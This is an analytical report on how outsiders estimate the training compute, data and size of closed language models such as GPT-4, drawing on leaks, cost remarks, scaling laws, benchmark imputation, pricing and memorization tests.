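OpenAI's remarks about cost are the best evidence from outside the leak, because they came from the company and predate the leak. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that he said it had cost more and did not elaborate. A year later, Fortune (2024) still quoted nothing more precise.

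A dollar budget can be converted to FLOP by dividing it by the price of a chip-hour and multiplying by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour. An A100 at 34% utilization performs 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP per hour. For its January 2023 article, SemiAnalysis surveyed startups and larger companies and found a price of about $1.50 per A100-hour. At that price, $100 million rents 67 million hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the leak's price of $1, the same budget is enough for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

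Both results are near the leaked compute, but Altman did not say what the money covered. If half of it went to salaries, experiments and failed runs, the final run at $1.50 per hour would have used only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. He also said "more than", which sets no upper limit. His remark makes a figure of 10^24 FLOP hard to believe, since the chip time would have cost only a few million dollars, but it is consistent with both 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25.

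Published costs for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they measure different things:

| Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Lost value of the hardware during the final run, plus energy |
| $63 million | Renting the chips for the final run at $1 per hour |
| $90 million | Lost value of the hardware over the whole development of the model |
| More than $100 million | Altman's remark, contents unknown |
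| $800 million | Buying the hardware |

The leaked cost of $63 million is slightly too high for the leaked inputs. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $54 to 60 million at $1 per chip-hour and $81 to 90 million at $1.50.

The figures of $40 million, $90 million and $800 million come from Cottier and colleagues. They consider rental prices a poor guide for companies that own their chips or have private deals, and found that using those prices roughly doubles the estimate on average. Instead, they estimate how much value the hardware lost during training. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that price by 1.66 for the rest of the server and 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip, or $766 million for 25,000 chips, close to their $800 million.

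They assume that hardware loses value by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a run of about 95 days would have begun in May. By then each chip and its share of the servers and network were worth about $17,500. The leaked run amounts to 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years, and their formula charges 32.2% of the value for each year of use:

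$17,500 × 6,500 × 0.322 ≈ $37 million

Energy accounts for most of the remaining $3 million. The published figures can't be used to check the leak, because they can be rebuilt from its chip count and number of training days. Cottier and colleagues took their data on training runs from Epoch AI's database, which relies on secondhand reports for GPT-4. If OpenAI used half as many chip-hours, the $40 million estimate is about double what it should be.

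Their other results suggest that a final run worth $40 million is compatible with Altman's remark that the project cost "more than" $100 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning raise a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. The median is 2.2, which would bring GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the development cost of the four models they studied in detail, and most of the rest was staff pay, including shares. At those proportions, GPT-4 would have cost $140 to 190 million in all. They consider their method accurate to between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate for models trained on ordinary GPUs, which gives a range of $12 to 160 million for GPT-4's final run.

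### Inflection's comparison

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the March 2024 launch post for a rival chatbot model, says the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute and the company's first model about 4%. The post gives no FLOP figure for any of the three models and doesn't explain how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) commented, "I wasn't aware that the compute used to train GPT-4 was public knowledge."

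An earlier Inflection announcement put the training compute of Inflection-2, the predecessor of Inflection-2.5, at 10^25 FLOP. If the newer and better model took at least as much, and that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But if GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of that is 8.4 × 10^24, which is less than Inflection-2 used. In its list of large models, Epoch AI dealt with this conflict by recording 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, or 48% of its GPT-4 estimate.

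The conflict is mild, because better training methods could have let Inflection-2.5 beat its predecessor with less compute, and a GPT-4 figure of 2.5 × 10^25 would be only a fifth above the usual one. The larger problem is that we don't know where Inflection got its figure for GPT-4's compute. It may have had inside information, or it may have used the number SemiAnalysis had published eight months before, in which case its 40% contains no new information about GPT-4.

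### Epoch AI's range

Epoch AI calculated its own estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run. For 25,000 A100s running for 95 days, that is 33% utilization. In *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from its database, Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch notes that the estimate is rough and based on much less information than most others in the database.

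At 34% utilization, the interval allows a run of 36 to 192 days on 25,000 chips, or a 95-day run on 9,400 to 50,500 chips. It also easily accommodates SemiAnalysis's lower chip count, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP from Hotz and Huang, and the minimum of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP implied by Inflection.

The interval is much narrower than the record's confidence label suggests. Its ends are a factor of 2.6 below the estimate and 2.1 above it, which would qualify as "Confident". Epoch AI labels the record "Speculative", which allows a factor of 31, because its information on the chips and the training time is secondhand. The label also covers the record's dataset size, which is marked as speculative too. The interval seems to describe the uncertainty if the reports are roughly right, without the added possibility, included in the label, that they are wrong.

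Taken literally, the label covers too wide a range. A factor of 31 in each direction runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom is only about twice GPT-3's compute. The top would require 25,000 A100s to run at full speed for 966 days, but fewer than 850 days passed between the A100's release in May 2020 and the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022. The interval is the better guide, though nobody at OpenAI has confirmed the chips or the training time it is based on.

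The uncertainty in GPT-4's training compute carries over to estimates that use GPT-4 as a unit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. That number falls to 11 if GPT-4's true compute was at the top of Epoch's interval and rises to 59 if it was at the bottom.

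## How much data GPT-4 was trained on

OpenAI has not confirmed any estimate of how much data GPT-4 was trained on. According to the SemiAnalysis leak, it was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Epoch AI converts that figure into 4.9 trillion unique words. A scaling rule that needs only the training compute gives a separate estimate of about 8.4 trillion tokens. This is the amount of data that would have made the best use of that compute, and OpenAI may have used a different amount.

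### From 13 trillion tokens to 4.9 trillion words

According to the leaked thread that Thompson preserved, the 13 trillion tokens include repeated passes over the same data. OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice and its code four times.

Little else is known about what the training data contained. The Decoder's summary of the leak lists two sources, CommonCrawl (a public web archive) and RefinedWeb (a filtered web dataset). RefinedWeb is very unlikely to be right, because it was built for the Falcon models, the first of which appeared in March 2023, seven months after GPT-4 finished training.

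Epoch AI counts data differently. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines dataset size as the number of distinct datapoints, however often the model sees them, and for a language model a datapoint is a word. The note on GPT-4 in *Compute-intensive models* therefore converts the leaked figure twice:

13 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 2 passes ≈ 4.9 trillion words

The note covers text only and leaves out the separate image dataset. Dividing everything by two also ignores the code, which OpenAI reportedly repeated four times. If code was a share f of the tokens seen, the number of unique tokens, in trillions, is

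13(1 − f)/2 + 13f/4 = 6.5 − 3.25f

The leak gives no value for f. It was 17% in Meta's data for Llama 3. At that share, GPT-4's dataset would have had 5.9 trillion unique tokens, or 4.5 trillion words. Epoch's shortcut would then be about 9% too high, a small error compared with the uncertainty in the 13 trillion figure.

The factor of 0.75 is a rule of thumb for English. Our World in Data's *Training dataset size* (2024) uses it, equating 100 tokens with about 75 words. The true ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for the Llama 2 tokenizer. Llama 3 therefore uses about a fifth fewer tokens than Llama 2 for the same English text.

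Epoch AI's database mixes units, which is a bigger problem for anyone comparing models. It lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion datapoints and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B at 6.8 trillion, both in words, but it lists Llama 3.1 405B at 16 trillion, which is Meta's figure of 15.6 trillion tokens, rounded. These numbers make Llama's dataset look more than three times the size of GPT-4's. Llama was trained on only 1.2 times as many tokens, counting repeats, and about 2.4 times as many unique tokens, assuming that Meta repeated little of its data. That seems likely because Meta describes a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

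Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart page built on Epoch's data, also gives the unit for language models inconsistently, as tokens in one paragraph and as words in another.

Better disclosure might not have prevented the confusion. The transparency index hosted by Stanford CRFM requires developers to report the size of their data to one significant figure, in a suitable unit and broken down by type. They don't have to say whether the number includes repeats, so OpenAI could have met the requirement by reporting either the tokens seen or the unique tokens.

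### Calculating data from compute

The figure of 8.4 trillion needs no leaked token count. It combines the 6ND rule with the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting this into C = 6ND gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 6D²/20

Solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives the square root of 7.0 × 10^25, or 8.4 trillion tokens. The matching model would have about 420 billion parameters.

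The estimate of D grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the compute raises D by only 41%. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's compute, 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives a range of 5.2 to 12.1 trillion tokens. The leaked figure of 13 trillion is just above that range, so uncertainty about compute can't quite account for it.

The assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter can account for the difference. For any ratio r, the same steps give D = √(rC/6). The leaked figures of 13 trillion tokens and 280 billion active parameters imply a ratio of 46, which gives 12.7 trillion tokens in the formula. The compute estimate can't show which ratio OpenAI chose. The rule also isn't an independent check on the leak, because the compute estimate relies on the chips and training time that SemiAnalysis reported.

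### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes a dense model trained compute-optimally on each token only once. GPT-4 reportedly isn't dense and was trained on some tokens more than once, and its ratio of 46 suggests that its training wasn't compute-optimal either.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models, and the best ratio for a mixture of experts may differ. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) cites scaling laws in which adding experts shifts the optimum toward fewer active parameters and more tokens. A ratio of 46 tokens per active parameter may therefore be closer to optimal for GPT-4 than it would be for a dense model.

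The effect of repeats is easier to quantify. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one epoch, a full pass through the data. Later passes teach the model less. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, trained models of 60 to 778 million parameters for one to four epochs and fitted this formula:

effective data = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))]

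U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs. R\* measures how slowly repeats lose value, and it rises with the number of unique tokens per parameter. For 6.5 trillion unique tokens and 280 billion active parameters, the fit gives an R\* of about 7.6, so two epochs would be worth 1.94 times as much as one. By this estimate, OpenAI lost very little by using its text twice. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from small dense models to one about 360 times larger.

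Repeated data has more effect on what D means. The rule gives the total tokens seen in training, including repeats, so the 8.4 trillion should not be compared directly with Epoch's 4.9 trillion, which counts unique words. The next table converts both estimates to the same units, in trillions, assuming two passes over all the data.

| Estimate | Tokens seen | Unique tokens | Unique words |
|---|---|---|---|
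| Leak | 13 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Scaling rule | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Another weakness of assuming compute-optimal training is that researchers disagree about the optimum. Even the three methods in the Chinchilla study give different answers. For the compute used to train DeepMind's Gopher, the first method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The third method, a fitted formula, gives 40 billion parameters, which by the 6ND rule implies 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

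Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran smaller experiments with budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The resulting scaling law suggested using 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the full training budget, or about 41 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) compares a Chinchilla-type law with a newer one by extrapolating both to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about GPT-4's compute and ten times beyond the data used to fit them. At that scale, the Chinchilla-type fit approaches 380 tokens per parameter, while the newer law gives 20 to 40.

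Applied to GPT-4's compute, these laws give very different amounts of data:

| Scaling law | Tokens per parameter | Tokens seen (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule of thumb | 20 | 8.4 |
| Chinchilla study, third method | about 80 | 17 |
| Meta's law, scaled down from its Llama result | about 42 | 12 |
| *Skaling*, newer law | 20–40 | 8–12 |
| *Skaling*, Chinchilla-type fit | about 380 | 36 |

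The two highest results deserve the least weight. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the Chinchilla fitting procedure overestimates the benefit of extra data in very data-heavy runs. The newer law in *Skaling* is also closer to the optima measured directly from the training runs.

Whether Meta's scaling law supports the leak depends on which of Meta's numbers one starts from. Starting from the 16.55 trillion tokens that Meta's paper states for Llama's own compute budget, one gets about 290 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens for GPT-4, which closely matches the leak. The constants printed in the same paper give only 10.5 trillion tokens for Llama's budget and 7.6 trillion for GPT-4. Rounding explains part of the gap, because changing the exponent by 0.005 changes the result by a third at this scale.

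Meta also found that the loss curve gets flatter around its minimum as compute increases. At GPT-4's scale, a developer could use a somewhat different ratio from the best one and lose little performance, so we couldn't be sure which ratio OpenAI chose even with a perfect scaling law.

### Testing the rule on disclosed models

We can test the rule on models whose token counts are public. In the table below, compute is 6 times active parameters times tokens seen, and predicted and actual tokens are in trillions. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, come from Apte, and the token count for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B comes from Epoch AI.

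| Model | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 | 15 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
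| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 5.6 | 32 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.0 | 36 | 9.0 |

The rule's predictions are within 40% of the actual figures for the two largest dense models. A fairly good prediction is expected for Llama 3.1 405B, which is close to the optimum under Meta's scaling law. The prediction for GPT-3 is more than three times too high because OpenAI trained it before the Chinchilla study, when developers favored large models and little data. The predictions for all the other models are too low by a factor of 3 to 9.

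Because the test calculates compute with the 6ND rule, its error comes only from the assumed ratio of 20 tokens per active parameter. Actual tokens divided by predicted tokens equals √(r/20), where r is the model's actual number of tokens per active parameter. Using Epoch AI's compute figure for Llama 3 70B, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would raise the prediction only from 4.6 to 5.1 trillion tokens.

The actual amounts of data in the table don't rise with compute as the rule requires. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for both the 70B and the 405B model, although the larger one took six times the compute. Qwen3-235B was trained on more than twice as much data as Llama 3.1 405B, with an eighth of the compute. Developers seem to assemble the best dataset they can and then train models of several sizes on it.

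Using the rule in reverse, to estimate compute from data, is much less accurate because it squares the error. For Qwen3-235B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it gives 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times the actual training compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 650 tokens per active parameter, the measure Apte recommends, which is far above the Chinchilla ratio. Dividing by total parameters instead gives exactly 20 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 22 for DeepSeek-V3. This makes DeepSeek appear to follow the Chinchilla ratio closely.

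### Why developers exceed the optimum

The Chinchilla ratio takes no account of what a model costs to run. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes after training, so its lifetime compute is roughly

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens it processes in use. Once T reaches three times D, running the model has taken as much compute as training it. A smaller model lowers that second cost for as long as people use it.

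With training compute fixed, multiplying the data by some factor means dividing the model's size by the same factor. The last column of the table therefore also shows how many times fewer operations each model needs per token than the compute-optimal dense model trained with the same compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the compute-optimal model would have about 165 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs 4.5 times fewer operations. The smaller model usually has a somewhat higher loss than the best possible for that training compute, or needs extra training to make up the difference.

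Researchers often call this overtraining, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does, though the word doesn't mean that the extra training harms the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tested. It also calculated that the best ratio rises once the number of tokens the model is expected to process in use approaches the number in pretraining. It is still unknown whether the improvement continues at higher ratios or holds for much larger models.

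The practice goes back several years. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma 7B, which was trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). The paper adds another reason for training small models longer. Some systems generate many answers to the same question, and a smaller model can generate more of them with the same compute. The paper finds that overtraining makes better use of compute when developers plan for this kind of use.

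Mixture-of-experts models also have high ratios because adding experts shifts the optimum, but Apte thinks this effect is too small to explain the values of 480 to 700 in recent large models. Lower running costs probably explain the rest.

The same reasoning may have applied to GPT-4. Patel and Wong wrote in 2023 that running large models costs several times as much as training them, and that it makes sense to train models meant for wide use well past the Chinchilla ratio. If OpenAI thought so in 2022, the token count should be above 8.4 trillion, which fits the leak. A ratio of 46 tokens per parameter would still be low by later standards.

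### Estimating undisclosed datasets in 2026

The rule is now a poor guide to most undisclosed datasets. Huang and colleagues collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models, meaning models before fine-tuning, and checked each against its source. Their medians show how far off a ratio of 20 would be for a typical model:

| Type of model | Median tokens per active parameter | Rule too low by a factor of |
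|---|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 | 18 |
| Dense, 1–10 billion | 1,040 | 7 |
| Dense, 10–100 billion | 210 | 3 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,640 | 9 |

The sample includes only models whose developers published both counts, so it can't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do with their closed models. The median for mixture-of-experts models is also well above the ratios of the three large ones Apte lists.

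A better estimate uses the same formula, D = √(rC/6), but takes r from models of similar size, type and date. For a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio gives 5.8 trillion tokens. Apte's range of 480 to 700 gives 28 to 34 trillion, and the median of 1,640 gives 52 trillion. Even if the compute is known exactly, reasonable choices of r can change the estimate by almost a factor of two.

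Larger budgets make the choice harder. At 10^26 FLOP, ratios of 480 to 700 would require 89 to 108 trillion tokens. The largest models use datasets of tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI, and CommonCrawl holds hundreds of trillions before filtering. A developer with that much compute might find more text, repeat what it has, generate artificial text or train a larger model instead, which would lower the ratio. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed in 2025, has a lower ratio. Epoch's figures of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 30 trillion tokens imply about 100 tokens per active parameter. The Chinchilla ratio would give 13 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of only 2.3.

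The token counts of models released around the same time are often a better starting point than compute for estimating how much data a model was trained on. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released between December 2024 and 2026, were all trained on between 15 and 36 trillion tokens. The token count of a similar model with an undisclosed dataset is probably in or near that range. This estimate is less reliable for closed models from the leading American companies, which may have far more compute and more licensed or synthetic text.

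Some dataset sizes that look like disclosures are calculated from compute. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, at 150 trillion datapoints, about four times as many as Qwen3-235B. That figure is close to the result of applying the 6ND rule to the listed 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses per token. If part of that compute went to reinforcement learning, the calculation treats that part as training on text and overstates the dataset's size.

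Compute can also be estimated from data. For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, *Compute-intensive models* starts from a report of about 500 terabytes of data, of which the company used about a tenth. At 167 million tokens per gigabyte, this comes to 8.35 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 6 and by a reported 500 billion parameters gives the listed compute of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the Chinchilla rule to that compute gives 9.1 trillion tokens, within 10% of the listed dataset. This agreement shows only that the estimated tokens and reported parameters happen to have a ratio near 20, the ratio the rule assumes.

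## Inferring compute from benchmark scores, prices and company remarks

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the hardware nor the size, so they can't use either direct method. They can still see the model's scores on public tests, its price and how fast it generates text, and sometimes an executive has mentioned what it cost. Researchers have used each of these clues to estimate a model's compute or size.

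### From benchmark scores to compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. Models with more training compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse to estimate compute, which it calls imputation:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, including models with known training compute.
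2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores of the models with known compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

The curve is S-shaped because weak models all score near the bottom and the best models all approach 100%. In its simplest form it is

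S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

S is the score as a fraction and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The constant m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the formula for step 3:

x = m + ln(S / (1 − S)) / k

Suppose that models score 50% at 10^24 FLOP and that k is 1.5. A score of 70% then corresponds to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and a score of 72% to 4.3 × 10^24, which is 16% more. Two points make a much bigger difference near the top of the curve, where 94% corresponds to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 96% to 1.3 × 10^26, almost twice as much. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

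The result also depends on which models go into step 2, because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. To estimate the compute of the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI used only models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch expected closed models such as GPT-4o to be more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models in the fit would have made the estimates for closed models too high.

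These curves give an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024.

### Testing imputation on known models

Epoch tested the method by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the missing model's compute from its scores. It also left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

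| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
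| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2, so the range seems to be based on very few models.

For Llama 3.1 405B, imputing compute from benchmark scores is about as accurate as the hardware method with a guessed utilization, which gave 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Imputation is much less accurate for DeepSeek-V2, because the curves estimate the compute other developers would have needed to reach its scores, and DeepSeek used far less.

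The method also distorts the differences between models. Llama 3.1 405B took six times as much compute as the 70B model, but their estimates differ by a factor of only 2.3 when the whole family is left out. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, took less than 10^25 FLOP to train but have estimates above that figure, which European law uses as a threshold.

### When imputation fails

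Imputation overestimates the compute of models newer than the ones used to fit the curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests how large the error could be. The researchers looked for models that matched an earlier leading model's capability with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of about 10 times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400 times. The researchers consider their method quite unreliable because they had so little data.

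If the compute needed falls 10 times a year, a model released six months after the reference models needs about a third of their compute for the same score. Imputation would then overestimate its compute by a factor of 3.2, or by 1.4 at the low end of the range and 20 at the high end. For this reason, Epoch did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the models on which Epoch did use the method.

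The error in inferring compute from benchmark scores probably depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the upper edge of scores from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. The curves show the best results that developers get from a given amount of pretraining compute. Curves fitted to older models held for newer ones to within 2% on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning the upper edge kept rising.

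A nearly fixed upper edge is hard to reconcile with a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given score, so leaving out mathematics benchmarks might remove much of the error. But compute estimated from the upper edge would be only a rough minimum, because a less efficient developer would have used more to reach the same score.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 score higher partly because they use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. A curve fitted to ordinary models would attribute that gain to training and so overestimate their training compute. Epoch therefore did not impute training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the method no longer works for them.

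Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also distort compute estimates, because the small model's scores partly reflect the compute that went into the larger one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saying that its training did not involve "a larger or more expensive model".

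### Size from price and speed

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. Smaller models are therefore usually faster and cheaper to run, and a developer's prices and speeds give a clue to size. These are the figures Erdil used in December 2024:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
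| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 |

Erdil calculated how fast and cheaply NVIDIA's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, assuming a cost of $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's price and speed were consistent with a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, as leaked, GPT-4o would have about 200 billion. Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 400 billion.

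Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of 2, partly because OpenAI's profit margin is unknown. Any error in the leaked size of GPT-4 would also carry over to the GPT-4o figure.

Estimating training compute from a model's size with the 6ND rule also requires the token count and the share of parameters that are active. We can still check whether the size and compute estimates for GPT-4o are consistent. If it is a dense model with 200 billion parameters, the imputed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies 32 trillion training tokens. That would be a lot for a model released in May 2024, but several later models used about as many.

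If GPT-4o is instead a mixture of experts with the same proportions as GPT-4, it has about 35 billion active parameters. The same compute would imply 180 trillion training tokens, five times as many as for Qwen3-235B. So GPT-4o probably uses a larger share of its parameters than GPT-4 did, or its compute estimate is too high, or its size estimate is too low. Errors of about a factor of two are ordinary for these methods, and doubling the size estimate while dividing the compute estimate by 2.2 would bring the token count down to 41 trillion.

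### Size from what a model remembers

A larger model can store more facts and text, so how much a model recalls can also be used to estimate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The paper used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models, with a 90% interval extending about a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate.

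*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how well it remembers 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The test shows the model 4 to 24 words of a text and asks for the next word. When Nikolić left each of 19 dense models out of the fit in turn, the estimate for the omitted model was always within a factor of 2 of its true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the test gives only a minimum size. It estimated 198 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion.

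The next table compares size estimates for three OpenAI models, in billions of parameters. The rare-fact estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from applying Li's relationship to their scores of 68.6% and 65.4%.

| Model | Leak, or price and speed | Famous texts (Nikolić) | Rare facts (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,800 | not tested | about 630 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 139 | about 390 |
| GPT-4.1 | no estimate | 122 | about 2,200 |

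The three estimates for GPT-4o are within a factor of 3 of each other. For GPT-4, Li's method gives an interval of about 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters, which just includes the leaked size.

The two estimates of GPT-4.1's size differ by a factor of 18. They don't strictly contradict each other, since GPT-4.1 may be a mixture of experts, in which case Nikolić's figure would be too low. Its size is almost unknown, because Nikolić concludes only that it has at least 111 billion parameters, and Li's interval goes up to 6.9 trillion.

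Even an accurate model size from these tests could give a poor estimate of compute. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, but training compute depends on the active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, using the correct total in the 6ND rule would make the compute estimate 18 times too high. Li's test also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

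### A remark about cost

Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The next table converts that to FLOP using the same method as for Altman's remark about GPT-4, assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of H100s at $2 to $4 per hour.

| Budget | Price per chip-hour | Utilization and number format | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $4 | 30%, 16-bit | 5.3 × 10^24 |
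| $30 million | $3 | 40%, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2 | 40%, 16-bit | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | $2 | 50%, 16-bit | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | $2 | 50%, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The highest result is 27 times the lowest. The budget accounts for a factor of 4, the price and the number format for a factor of 2 each, and utilization for the remaining 1.7.

Epoch AI used a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "a few tens of millions of dollars", to estimate that its training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It recorded 3.4 × 10^25, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

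For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that would take about 25 million H100-hours, costing $51 million at $2 per hour or $101 million at $4. The remark therefore fits the imputed figure if Anthropic paid a fairly low price. It rules out much larger figures, since 10^27 FLOP would have cost at least $1.4 billion on the same assumptions.

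### Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

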